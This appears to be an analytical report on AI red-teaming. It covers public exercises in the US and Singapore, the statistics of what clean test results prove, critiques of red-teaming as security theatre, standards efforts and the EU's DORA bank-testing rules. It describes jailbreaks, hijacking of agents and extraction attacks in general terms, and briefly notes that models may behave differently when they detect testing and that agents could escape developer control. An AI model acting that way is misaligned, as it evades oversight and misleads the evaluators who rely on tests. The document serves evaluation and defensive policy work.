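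The best red-teamers went on to a second exercise in October 2024, at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. Kennedy and colleagues write that the organisers chose them from the 30 highest scorers and had them attack products from four companies, including tools that generated video or answered questions about documents. The red-teamers also had to judge whether NIST's list of generative AI risks was a useful guide for red-teaming. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* says around 40 researchers found 139 new ways to break the systems, but that political pressure reportedly kept the results from being published.

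If that account is right, the companies may have learned something, but other developers and the public missed most of the benefit. When Kennedy and colleagues, some of whom helped organise the exercise, discussed its design a year later, they still referred to an "undisclosed U.S. government partner". The figure of 139 is hard to interpret without the report, because a count doesn't show how serious the weaknesses were.

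### Singapore's two challenges

Most red-teaming is in English and reflects American or European concerns. In November 2024 the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singaporean government agency, brought together 54 experts from nine Asian countries to look for cultural bias in four models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and a version of Meta's Llama. The experts worked first in English and then in their own languages. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) records 2,209 submissions, of which trained annotators accepted 1,335. Another 308 people took part online that December, and 1,887 of their 3,104 submissions were accepted.

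The experts had to write like ordinary users, without tricks. One asked in Hindi where in India a neighbour who cooked smelly food was from, and the model named a state. Another asked for two short speeches to persuade the founders of a Japanese company, a man and a woman, to adopt a dress code. The model appealed to the company's reputation in the speech to the man and to team morale in the speech to the woman. Questions that sounded flattering, such as which province had the prettiest people, easily drew biased answers.

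IMDA reports that 86% of the successful attempts at the in-person event took only one prompt, but this figure partly reflects how the event was scored. Experts earned three points for success with one prompt, one point for success with three, and nothing for more than that, so they had an incentive to use few prompts. IMDA had a good reason for this rule, since single prompts are easier to turn into benchmarks.

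It also reports that 69% of the successes were in regional languages and 31% in English. This fits IMDA's suspicion that safeguards work less well outside English, but the figures are shares of all successes, not success rates. IMDA acknowledges that the experts may simply have been better at finding bias in their own languages. Some of the models also didn't officially support some of the languages, which makes it hard to tell whether a failure came from a weak safeguard or from the model's limited ability in the language.

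The organisers found annotation the hardest part. People disagreed about which answers were harmful, and annotators disliked choosing between "harmful" and "not harmful" in borderline cases. When a man from Bihar asked where to look for a partner and the model suggested cities in Bihar, a tester flagged the answer as not inclusive enough, although IMDA thought it might be sensible. IMDA also came to doubt prompts that forced a model to choose between two groups, because the model may pick whichever comes first. It recommends clearer guidance on such cases and more than one annotator for regional languages.

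A second challenge in January 2026 fixed some of these problems. More than 80 people from 14 countries tried to extract hidden information from simulated applications, so each attempt clearly succeeded or failed. They faced the same seven tasks in English and in a regional language, and the organisers counted attempts as well as successes. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) groups the attacks into four broad types. Two types succeeded more often in the regional languages than in English, at 53% against 22% and 59% against 48%. A third worked about equally well in both, and the fourth worked better in English, at 38% against 26%.

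This is stronger evidence than the 2024 figures that safeguards can be weaker in other languages, though not against every attack. It is still limited because practice on a task in one language could help with the same task in the other, and the applications ran on two fairly small open models instead of leading commercial ones. The testers also found that the same prompt could fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. An approach that worked well in Vietnamese did not work as well in other regional languages, so a developer can't safely assume that results in one Asian language apply to the rest.

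Both challenges led to further work. IMDA said it would use the 2024 data to build benchmarks for cultural bias, and would look for ways to automate testing because relying entirely on people was so expensive.

### Government testers as referees

Government institutes have also helped run contests on AI agents, models that use tools and take actions for a user. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute funded one organised by the testing company Gray Swan. Gray Swan says the institute helped calibrate the automated judging and handled every appeal that needed a human decision. The US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, was a co-judge. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies contributed to a prize pool of $171,800.

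The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* appears to cover the same contest, and its headline gives the main result. When many skilled people compete for money, they are likely to make each agent fail at least once, so the result is weak evidence of how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. It does undermine any company's claim that its agent is secure against all attacks. An agent can also do more harm than a chatbot when it follows an attacker's instructions, because it may send data or change files.

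These contests tested whether attackers could turn an agent against its user, while the UK institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra and its successor measured how well the models could hack. A model could be very good at hacking and hard to hijack, or the reverse, so a government would have to run both kinds of test to assess both. Tests of hacking skill also carry risks, as the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face showed.

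### What does the public add?

Kennedy and colleagues argue for opening red-teaming to the public because company teams may be too similar to one another and too attached to the company's own idea of harm, whereas a public exercise can draw on a whole country's experience. They add that it could help small businesses that build on other companies' models and can't afford their own red team. Several of them organised the exercises they describe, so they are hardly neutral, but Singapore's challenge supports their point about drawing on wider experience. An English-speaking team in California would probably not notice a model misusing a Thai idiom in a way that insulted older women.

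None of these exercises had a public team and a company team test the same model for the same length of time, so there is no good measure of how much the public finds that insiders would miss. For some tasks, expertise seems to matter more than the number of participants. The 54 people at Singapore's first event were mostly specialists in subjects such as linguistics and sociology. They each produced about 25 accepted submissions in half a day, compared with about six each from the online participants. However, the two groups worked under different conditions, and the number of submissions doesn't measure their quality.

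Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public events for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*. They conclude that the events were valuable for teaching people how generative AI works and where it fails, but that organisers invited the public only to evaluate systems that companies had already built, not to help decide what to build.

The exercises support this, although participants influenced some decisions about the tests. At DEF CON in 2023, participants worked through a list others had written. A year later, they could argue with the judges, who changed the rules partly in response to participants' behavior. Singapore went furthest by asking its experts to define the problem before testing began. The experts named the three kinds of bias that mattered most in each country and had IMDA add caste for India and physical appearance for South Korea.

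That is real influence over what counts as a failure, which companies otherwise mostly decide for themselves, but it does not extend to the product. Singh and colleagues want members of the public to have a say earlier, while a system is still in development. For the medical chatbot, this would mean asking patients whether they wanted it to handle emergencies at all before inviting them to find where it handled them badly.

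## What can a red-team result prove?

Red-teaming is better at showing that a model is unsafe than at showing that it is safe, because a successful attack proves that the model has a flaw, while a failed attack proves only that this attack failed. How much better depends on how common the flaw is and how hard the testers looked.

Even a reported success needs checking. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes an automated test that reported many successful jailbreaks. People who read the answers found that most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase the scoring program was searching for. On the paper's rough figures, the scorers that come with most red-teaming tools catch 90% of real successes but also flag 30% of harmless answers. If 10 of 1,000 attacks worked, such a scorer would flag nine of them along with 297 harmless answers, so only about 3% of its reported successes would be real.

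A confirmed success also does not show how often the flaw appears. If a tester gets the medical chatbot to recommend a dangerous dose, the company knows this can happen, but not whether it will happen to one patient in ten or one in ten million.

### How much does a clean result rule out?

If a red team makes n independent attempts, each with the same chance p of success, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^n. When all of them do fail, statisticians conventionally rule out any value of p for which that chance is below 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives an upper limit on p of 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Above about 30 attempts, this limit is close to 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three.

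| Clean attempts | Highest success rate not ruled out | Successes at that rate in a million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 9,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

After 3,000 attempts with no harmful answers, a model could still give about 1,000 harmful answers in a million attempts. This is the highest rate the test can't rule out, not an estimate of the true rate, which could be zero.

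Medicine uses the same rule when a drug trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against concluding from "zero events detected" that a treatment is harmless, and advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the trial looked, how many patients it included and how long it followed them. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require the rule, although it can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. Readers can't apply the rule to Anthropic's statement that it found no critical jailbreak in Fable 5.1, because the summary of the system card omits the number of attempts.

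Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the value of a clean result depends on how rare the harm is, disagreeing with critics who consider clean results close to worthless. Suppose two models are each tested on 520 prompts, and one gives harmful answers twice as often as the other. If the worse model fails once in 100 prompts, then on Kaur's figures a clean result is almost 14 times as likely from the better one. If the worse model fails once in 1,000 prompts, a clean result is only 1.3 times as likely from the better one, so it is very weak evidence of which model is safer.

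In the first of these cases, even one failure would suggest that the model is the better one, since the worse one would fail about five times on average. That failure would prove the flaw exists and suggest that it is fairly rare.

A few hundred prompts without a failure can therefore provide useful evidence about common problems, such as false statements about drugs, but very little about rare and catastrophic ones. Kaur calculates that if an unsafe model fails once in 100 prompts, testers need 299 prompts to keep its chance of passing below 5%. If it fails once in 100,000, they need almost 300,000. Nobody knows which of these rates is realistic for help with biological weapons, and Kaur does not claim to.

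Researchers have tried to estimate risks that a test of practical size could miss. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely each prompt was to produce a harmful answer, instead of only recording whether it did. They found that the highest of these probabilities rises predictably with the number of prompts, and used this to forecast failures across up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) deals with prompts that usually get a safe answer but occasionally a harmful one. Its method samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which gives harmful answers often enough to count, and uses those samples to estimate the original model's rate. Both methods are still limited to starting from prompts that somebody thought to try.

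### Attackers learn from one another

The rule of three assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Test prompts are often not independent, because testers write many of them from one template, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ measures how similar the answers to prompts from the same template are. With 25 prompts per template and a ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 3,000 attempts then count as about 880 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1,000 successes in a million to about 3,400. Kaur treats this as a rough approximation, but similar prompts always weaken a clean result.

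Human attackers fit the coin-toss assumption even less well. An expert who gets a refusal changes the next prompt, so Kaur counts the expert's whole campaign as one trial. Suppose five experts work separately, send 600 prompts each, and all fail. Treating these as 3,000 independent attempts would put the upper limit on the success rate at 0.1% per prompt, but if they are treated as five campaigns, a success rate of 45% per campaign can't be ruled out (1 − 0.05^(1/5)).

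A failed campaign can be good evidence that a model is safe if the red team is skilled. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a team would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. A failed campaign is then nine times as likely if the model is safe, which is about as informative as a clean run of 4,400 benchmark prompts for a one-in-1,000 harm. But if the team would break the safe model 85% of the time, failure is only 1.5 times as likely if the model is safe. A developer can measure how often the team breaks unsafe models by having it attack a model known to have the flaw. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models, but that almost none report how often their testers succeed against them.

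Attackers also share what works. Suppose, for illustration, that one attempt in 100,000 finds a new jailbreak. A test of 3,000 attempts would almost certainly miss it, and a million independent attempts would succeed about ten times. But if the first person to find the jailbreak posts it online, 10,000 people each try it once, and it works half the time, there will be about 5,000 more successes. Testers could not have predicted this from their measured success rate, even if that rate was accurate.

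Success rates can also mislead when used to compare models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* likens some published comparisons to a medical study that compares three-year survival on an old treatment with two-year survival on a new one. In red-teaming, one tester may allow a single attempt per prompt, while another counts a success if any of ten attempts works. If attempts are independent and each has a 2% chance of working, the first tester would report a success rate of 2% and the second about 18% for the same model. The rates are comparable only if both testers used the same threat model and judged success in the same way.

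### How many flaws are left?

A regulator may also want to know how many flaws the testers missed. If two teams test the same model separately, the overlap between their findings can help estimate that number.

Suppose team A finds 20 flaws, team B finds 15, and five are on both lists. Team A found one third of team B's flaws. If it also found one third of all flaws, the total is about 60. The general formula multiplies the two teams' counts and divides by the overlap: 20 × 15 ÷ 5 = 60. Together the teams found 30 different flaws (20 + 15 − 5), which leaves about 30 unfound.

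Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations from the number of marked animals they catch a second time. The simple formula assumes that every defect is equally easy to find, as Briand, El Emam and colleagues explain in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*. It also assumes that the teams search independently.

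Red teams that think alike break the second assumption. Suppose the two teams had hired similar people and started from the same collection of jailbreaks, so that ten flaws were on both lists instead of five. The formula would then give a total of 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30 flaws. The teams would have found 25 of them, so only five would seem to remain. The search would look nearly complete, even though the model could have just as many flaws as before. Easily found flaws have the same effect, because both teams find them.

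Briand and colleagues tested the method on documents with known defects, which software professionals at NASA had inspected. The estimates were usually too low. With fewer than four inspectors, none of the formulas was accurate enough, including some that allowed for differences between defects or inspectors. With four or five inspectors, the best formulas were typically off by 5% to 16%. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also report that the method underestimates the remaining faults. Adding a third team would also help researchers check whether the first two are independent. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, which reviews similar estimates of disease, explains that this check requires at least three sources.

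Counting flaws is also harder in AI models than in those documents. A hundred jailbreaks may exploit a single weakness, so the teams must agree on what makes two findings the same. The developer must also leave the model unchanged until both teams have finished. With only two teams, a regulator should treat the estimate as more likely too low than too high. It can therefore use an estimate of 30 remaining flaws to justify more testing, but should be wary of ending the search because the estimate is only five.

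### Testing the model and testing the system

Any red-team result applies to one version of a model in one setting. Developers update models after testing, and an updated model can answer badly where it previously answered well, as happened in the medical exercise with successive OpenAI models. The product that people use may have filters, search tools or access to records that the tested model lacked. Models may also behave differently when they detect that someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

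Majumdar and colleagues object that AI red-teaming concentrates on the model and neglects the system around it. They propose both micro-level red-teaming, which attacks the model, and macro-level red-teaming, which examines the whole system, including the people who run and use it, through seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement.

A macro-level team for the medical chatbot would start before the chatbot was built, by asking whether patients needed one. At the design stage it would look at how the chatbot conveys uncertainty and whether patients might rely on it too much. After launch it would check whether staff could still notice a serious complaint among many false alarms, and whether the answers were getting worse as medical knowledge changed. When the company closed the service, the team would look at what happened to the stored conversations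 and to the patients who had depended on the chatbot.

The 2024 DEF CON contest supports the case for testing more than the model, since many of the reported failures came from a faulty blocking program rather than OLMo itself. But a result that finds no problems is harder to interpret when the exercise is wider. Nobody can calculate a 95% limit on the risk that patients will rely too much on a chatbot. Much of the macro-level work also overlaps with impact assessments and audits. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal would require organisational change and new tools, and that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer to AI. They also think testing before release cannot anticipate every problem, so they want monitoring to continue afterwards.

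More modestly, a regulator could require tests of both the model and the finished product. Feffer and colleagues report that OpenAI and Mozilla recommended evaluation at both levels in their comments to NIST.

### Is red-teaming security theatre?

"Security theatre" means measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. Feffer and colleagues argue that red-teaming verges on this when companies or officials offer it as the answer to every concern about AI. Their argument has four main premises:

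1. Nobody agrees on what red-teaming is, so the word alone does not tell the public what a company did.
2. Exercises have no settled scope or structure. Each covers a limited set of flaws, and the choice of testers affects which ones they find.
3. No standard governs what testers report, so outsiders may not learn what the exercise covered, what it cost or whether it met its goals.
4. The follow-up is often unclear. Red-teaming could therefore become an "approval-stamping process", in which a company offers the fact that it held an exercise as an assurance.

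The first premise has held up well. The EU now requires adversarial testing without defining it, and Feffer and colleagues found that even companies experienced in red-teaming wanted clearer guidance from NIST. The second premise is also true, but it proves less, because every kind of test covers only some flaws. That is a reason not to rely on red-teaming alone.

The third premise is weaker than it was in 2024, because some system cards are now very detailed and SecureBio has shown how much an outside tester can publish. Still, when Kaur reviewed nine public documents on frontier models, only one result included the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. Even exact numbers can mislead. In its Claude 2 card, Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts had produced an answer judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But it had sampled five answers per prompt, so readers can't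 tell what share of all answers was harmful.

The record on the fourth premise is mixed. Feffer and colleagues found that developers mostly said little in public about the jailbreaks researchers published, and that the weaknesses largely persisted. One exception was an attack that made ChatGPT reveal its training data. OpenAI made the attack less likely to work, but only after the researchers published it, 90 days after telling the company. OpenAI acted much faster in 2026, when it repaired the weakness SecureBio had found before it released GPT-6.2 Astra.

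Feffer and colleagues object to the use of red-teaming as a catch-all response to regulators' concerns. Defenders of red-teaming can reply that it finds problems other methods miss, as it seems to have done in all six of Feffer and colleagues' cases. If the developer then fixes those problems, the product is safer, however the company publicizes the exercise. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks red-teaming is useless, but Feffer and colleagues don't think that.

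Companies may also do better work than they describe, so poor public definitions don't show that private practice is poor. Feffer and colleagues relied on public documents, and they accept that industry may use red-teaming effectively in private. OpenAI's decision to slow development after expert tests of GPT-6 Astra suggests that testing inside a company can have serious consequences. But rigorous private testing can't reassure people who have no way to check it, and a thorough exercise and a hasty one could lead to much the same paragraph in a system card.

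Neither reply answers the narrower criticism, because it concerns the assurances companies draw from red-teaming more than the testing itself. That criticism would be much weaker if outsiders could tell a thorough exercise from a hasty one.

### When red-teaming works

In their 2023 policy brief for Data & Society, Friedler and colleagues listed four conditions under which red-teaming works and four roughly corresponding conditions under which it does not.

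| Red-teaming works when | It doesn't work when |
|---|---|
| The flaws are well defined, such as revealing a private card number | The outcome is complex or contested, such as whether a system is "fair" |
| Outside groups get access to the system and learn the results | The process and the system are closed to outsiders |
| It is part of a broader assessment | Someone means it as a seal of approval |
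| Those responsible have committed plans and resources to deal with the findings | Those plans, resources or commitments are missing |

The second pair is too strict if the goal is to find flaws, since a closed team can do that well. Friedler and colleagues are partly concerned with public trust, which a closed exercise does little to build. They add that a company testing privately must take extra care to include people far enough from the system's creation to notice unexpected failures.

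The first pair fits Singapore's experience, where annotators disagreed about bias but could easily tell whether an application had revealed hidden information. Friedler and colleagues would examine harms that are hard to define with other tools, including impact assessments, external audits and public consultation. On the last pair, they want the staff and money for repairs in place before the exercise begins. If the product is already in use, they also want a way for people it has harmed to seek redress.

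Their warning about seals of approval has the same basis as the arithmetic. A red team can assess only the tests it runs, so it can't guarantee that every other interaction will be safe or fair. The medical chatbot's testers could truthfully report that 3,000 independent attempts to obtain a dangerous dose had failed and that up to one in 1,000 similar attempts might still succeed, but patients couldn't learn either fact from a "red-teamed" badge on the website.

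## What would a standard for red-teaming have to specify?

A useful standard would let someone who wasn't at a red-teaming exercise work out what the testers attacked, how hard they tried and what would have counted as a failure. In December 2023 NIST asked the public for advice on the red-teaming guidelines that Biden's executive order required, and Feffer and colleagues analysed the replies. Even companies that had red-teamed their own models asked for a clearer definition of red-teaming. Google complained that people used the term as a "catch-all" for AI safety testing, and called this "confusing and potentially counter-productive". The Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, wanted global standards, and Meta suggested that NIST collect examples of good practice.

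The replies also showed why a definition was needed. Hugging Face wrote that red-teaming prompts look like ordinary language, which would leave out attacks that use strings of gibberish. OpenAI said it red-teamed ChatGPT again whenever it changed the product's interface, even if the underlying model stayed the same. Google wanted outside red-teaming only where it was "necessary and technologically feasible", while civil society groups thought it indispensable. Small companies' replies often read like sales pitches for their own testing products, so some requests for a standard were self-interested.

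### Outlines and drafts

Three years later, NIST has not issued a finished standard for red-teaming. By September 2024 it had released a draft on managing misuse risk, AI 800-1, for comment, but in January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's order, including its instruction to write guidelines.

In March 2025 NIST tried another approach and announced "zero drafts", early texts that it writes with public input and offers to private standards bodies as proposals for voluntary standards. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) outlines one such text. According to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Seeks Comments on Outline for AI Testing* (2025), the text is meant to help people tailor tests to particular systems and uses. In August 2026 NIST still listed it as an outline, and a finished draft would probably change once a standards body took it up.

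NIST's AI testing centre, CAISI, has made more progress on the tests that are easiest to standardise. ExecutiveGov reports that it released a public draft, AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks. Another NIST document, AI 800-3, argues that evaluators should state the statistical model they use to analyse their results. On red-teaming, NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* recommends competitions for assessing the security of AI systems, but the post does not set a standard.

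NIST is developing security guidance separately. A preliminary draft of its *Cyber AI Profile* was open for comment until January 2026. According to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026), a NIST manager said that May that he expected the next version "sometime this summer", along with sets of security controls for different kinds of AI system. The profile covers protecting AI systems and defending against attacks that use AI. It would help a hospital protect the records behind a medical chatbot, but not judge the chatbot's advice.

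ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies that work together on AI, are developing the document closest to what the companies asked for. It is titled "Red teaming", and the scope registered by ISO includes definitions, how to choose objectives, methods for planning and running an exercise, and procedures for reporting the findings. The project began in April 2025. DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, a page from the German standards institute, still listed it as a work item in August 2026.

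Singapore has proposed a companion document on testing generative AI with benchmarks and red-teaming, according to Smart Cities World's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems*. A working group had prepared a draft by June 2026, but it builds on the unfinished red-teaming document, according to BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*. The part of the series that ISO (2025) published in November 2025 is a general overview, under which testers choose their methods according to a system's risks.

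The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a brief called "What is Red Teaming?" in October 2023. No later title on its *Publications* page, which runs to July 2026, mentions red-teaming. The companies now write about "evaluations" and "assessments" instead. For example, the Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) outlines how member companies use outsiders to check safety claims "where appropriate". Governments and the companies' own system cards still use the term "red-teaming", though dropping it may be sensible because it is vague.

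### The questions to answer

Feffer and colleagues offer a list of questions as a starting point. Before an exercise, the organisers would identify the exact version of the model, its existing safeguards and its stage in the life cycle. They would describe the threat model, name the vulnerability they are looking for, explain why they chose it over others, and state how much of that risk is acceptable. They would also decide what would make the exercise a success and whether others could reproduce it.

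Organisers should explain whom they included and excluded as testers, how many of the testers came from outside, what expertise the testers had, what blind spots they might share and what they stood to gain by taking part.

For the exercise itself, Feffer and colleagues ask about time, computing power, instructions, access to the model, permitted methods and automated tools. One of their best questions is whether the testers' resources realistically match the adversary's. A team with one afternoon and access only to a public chatbot can't represent a criminal group that has months.

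After the exercise, the organisers should record what it cost, how well it met the criteria set beforehand, and who will see the report. They should also say who is responsible for each fix and how anyone will know that it worked.

Most of these questions would improve almost any system card, but a standard would also have to specify which answers are good enough. A company could answer them all honestly ("one afternoon", "two employees", "no threshold") and have done very little. The list also covers whether an exercise has a time limit, but not what would justify ending a search that has found nothing. Feffer and colleagues present it as the start of a conversation, not as final guidelines.

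### A specification for one risk

Suppose a regulator wanted a standard test of whether a medical chatbot recommends dangerous doses of common medicines. The numbers below are illustrative, but a real specification would need to set a value for each of the same quantities.

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Version tested | The version planned for release, with its filters, search tool and standing instructions, and the same model without the filters. The developer changes nothing until the test ends. |
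| Threat model | A patient or parent acting in good faith, with no technical skill, who leaves out facts or insists on a false belief. Deliberate attackers get a separate test. |
| Team | Eight pharmacists and doctors and 20 patients and carers, including native speakers of every language the service offers |
| Access | The ordinary patient's screen for everyone. The experts also use the version without filters. |
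| Effort | 840 scenarios, each run five times on the release version, and 20 working days of open-ended searching by the experts |
| Success criterion | An attack succeeds if the chatbot recommends a dose above the limit in a named medical reference for the person described. Two pharmacists judge separately, and a third settles disagreements. |
| Pass mark | No successful attacks in the 4,200 scripted conversations, and refusals of no more than 5% of a matching set of safe questions |
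| Stopping rule | The testers run every planned conversation. After a failure and a fix, they start again with new scenarios. The open-ended search continues past day 20 until five days go by without a new kind of serious failure. |

The first row calls for two versions because a failure in the finished product doesn't show which part of it failed. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) says that when safety gets worse outside English, the fault may lie in the model, in the filters around it or in both, and the developer has to test them separately to know which to repair.

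Five runs of one scenario tend to go the same way, so the 4,200 conversations count as fewer independent attempts. If the similarity between runs (ρ) is 0.1, correcting for similar prompts leaves 3,000 attempts. If none of the conversations produced a dangerous answer, that would be enough to rule out a rate above about one in 1,000 for conversations like these. But ρ is an assumption, and at 0.5 only 1,400 attempts would be left. AI 800-3 advises testers to state such assumptions, and a standard should require them to do so.

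Good products can easily fail under this pass mark. A chatbot that gave a dangerous dose once in 10,000 conversations, a tenth of the limit, would still fail about 26% of the time (1 − 0.9999^3,000). A regulator could make such failures rarer by allowing a few dangerous answers in a much larger test, but that would cost more.

The standard has to fix the number of attempts beforehand and make the developer disclose every failed run. A developer that failed because of one bad answer would probably ask to continue, and could point out that one failure in about 4,750 independent attempts supports the same limit as none in 3,000. But allowing extra attempts only after a failure makes the test easier to pass. A chatbot that really fails once in 1,000 conversations has a 5% chance of passing the original 3,000-attempt test, and about a 7.6% chance if its developer may add 1,750 attempts after a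 single failure. If the developer may take the whole test ten times, the same unimproved chatbot has a 40% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.95^10).

The open-ended search can't have a pass mark of this kind, because its testers change their approach as they learn. Stopping after five days without a new finding is a rule of thumb for when to stop paying experts, and doesn't show that nothing is left to find. This arithmetic also can't settle whether one dangerous answer in 1,000 is acceptable, and a medicines regulator might well say that it isn't.

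### Harms that people disagree about

Replies about doses are fairly easy to judge because pharmacists mostly agree on the limits. But suppose someone tells the chatbot they will take an illegal drug tonight whatever it says, and asks how to avoid an overdose. Some doctors would want it to answer because the advice could save a life, while others would see the answer as encouragement. One red team could record the reply as a success and another could record it as a failure, and more testing would not settle the disagreement.

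Feffer and colleagues call such disputed risks "dissentive", as opposed to "consentive" ones. They class even instructions for building a bomb as dissentive, because some people would accept such an answer in some contexts and related information is in encyclopedias and popular fiction. Researchers still constantly test whether models will give these instructions. Many developers have said that their models should refuse, so an answer shows that a safeguard failed, whether or not it made anyone more dangerous.

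A standard could use the same approach for other disputed harms. The developer would publish its rule before the test, and the red team would check whether the model breaks it. Testers can often agree on whether an answer breaks a written rule even when they disagree about the rule. This makes the test more reliable, but it lets the developer decide what counts as harm, so a developer with lax rules could pass easily.

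Some of the rules could come from outside the standards body. Legislatures and courts have already set some, for example by banning discrimination in hiring. Medical bodies could decide what a chatbot should tell drug users, as they already do for clinics. For cultural bias, the organisers of Singapore's red-teaming exercise let experts from each country say which stereotypes mattered there. ISO's committees know about testing but have no particular authority to decide what is offensive in India. Governments have that authority, but they may also add political requirements, as China has with its "core socialist values".

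Feffer and colleagues also ask whose values a test reflects. They mention a benchmark built to measure alignment with Chinese values, and a warning from other researchers that many tests may reflect the values of the English-speaking or Western world. A single international definition of harmful speech therefore seems unlikely, and perhaps undesirable. A standard could more realistically require the developer to name who wrote the definition, publish it before testing and report how often the judges disagreed. It should also require a count of unnecessary refusals, since one study that Feffer and colleagues cite found models that would refuse to explain how to buy a can of Coke.

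### How the EU tests its banks

The best working example of detailed red-teaming rules is the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), whose Articles 26 and 27 govern threat-led penetration tests of financial firms.

Supervisors choose which firms must test. They consider how much a firm matters to the financial sector, whether its failure could threaten financial stability, and how risky its technology is. The smallest firms are exempt. A supervisor can ask a firm to test more or less often than every three years.

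The firm lists the systems behind its critical or important functions, including any it has outsourced, and proposes which functions the test should cover. The supervisor then has to validate that scope, so a bank can't satisfy the law by testing only unimportant systems.

Suppose the functions include payments. A threat intelligence supplier studies who might attack the bank and how. It might report that a criminal group has been getting into similar banks through staff email. The red team then imitates that group on the bank's live systems. Only a small team inside the bank knows about the test, so the test also shows whether the security staff notice an intruder. The European Commission's detailed rules of 2025 require at least 12 weeks of active attack.

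Article 27 requires testers to have proven expertise in threat intelligence, penetration testing and red-teaming, and to carry insurance against misconduct and negligence. They must also hold a certificate from an accreditation body in a member state or follow a formal code of conduct, and an independent party must vouch for how they manage the risks of the test. Where the law allows a bank to use its own staff, it needs approval from its supervisor, who checks that the staff have enough resources and no conflict of interest. The threat intelligence must still come from outside the bank.

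Once the authority has the findings, the repair plans and proof that the test followed the rules, it issues the attestation. Supervisors in other EU countries can recognise it, so the firm doesn't have to repeat the test for each of them. The attestation covers only how the test was conducted, so a bank could receive one even if its red team had broken into every system tested.

### What carries over to AI

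Sinha and colleagues want AI red-teaming to develop as a branch of cyber red-teaming. Much of what they recommend is already in DORA, though they don't discuss it. They want the red team and its host to agree on written rules of engagement that cover scope, the threat model, legal protection for testers and the timing of disclosure. They say the host should let testers publish after a grace period, and testers should stay within the agreed bounds. They also want threat models based on evidence about real attackers, because AI red teams often work hard on a jailbreak without asking whether a web search would give the same information.

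Having a regulator validate the scope of the test would carry over well to AI. Developers now largely decide which harms their red teams look for, and a regulator that had to approve the list could add harms the developer would rather avoid. An attestation that covers only how the test was conducted would also suit AI, because nobody can certify that a model has no flaws left.

DORA also has a provision for shared suppliers that AI regulators could copy. When several financial firms depend on one technology company, they can in some circumstances share a single pooled test of it. If 50 health services build chatbots on the same model, one thorough test of the model and a smaller test of each chatbot would make more sense than 50 full tests.

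Other parts fit AI less well. Banks test systems that are already running, but a developer needs to know whether a model can help make a weapon before anyone can use the model. Banks also have a long record of thefts to learn from. There is little such evidence for the rarest and worst misuses of AI, so the threat model has to be partly guesswork. Sinha and colleagues accept speculative threat models for new kinds of attack, as long as testers ground them in what is known and stick to them.

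The adversary can also be a worried parent, as in the dosage test, or the AI agent itself, as in a test of whether it escapes its developer's control. Sinha and colleagues compare the agent to an employee who turns against the company. Testing for such harms takes psychologists, chemists or virologists as well as hackers, so DORA's conditions for testers would need a different list of skills for each risk.

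Chance also plays a larger part in testing AI than in testing conventional systems. A misconfigured server usually stays open to anyone who knows how to exploit it, while a chatbot may refuse a request four times and comply on the fifth. Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend randomised and repeated testing, and a standard for AI needs to specify the number of attempts, which DORA does not.

The biggest difference is in repair, although Sinha and colleagues point out that ordinary computing also has a few weaknesses with no known fix, such as Spectre, a family of flaws in modern processors. The industry responds by blocking known attacks, making new ones harder to carry out and adding other layers of defence. Sinha and colleagues suggest treating an unfixable AI weakness as a class and each way of exploiting it as a separate vulnerability. A repair plan for the medical chatbot might then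 say that the developer has blocked one prompt that poses as a doctor's order, that the model still defers to confident users, and that a separate program now checks every dose. A supervisor could check all three statements, but would learn very little from a promise to have "fixed the jailbreak".

### How much detail?

DORA can be detailed because banks and their testers had years of practice before it became law. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI is not yet ready for that level of detail. It compares principles, such as a requirement that AI systems be safe and secure, with rules, such as a prescribed protocol for testing them. Rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but lead to more argument about what they require.

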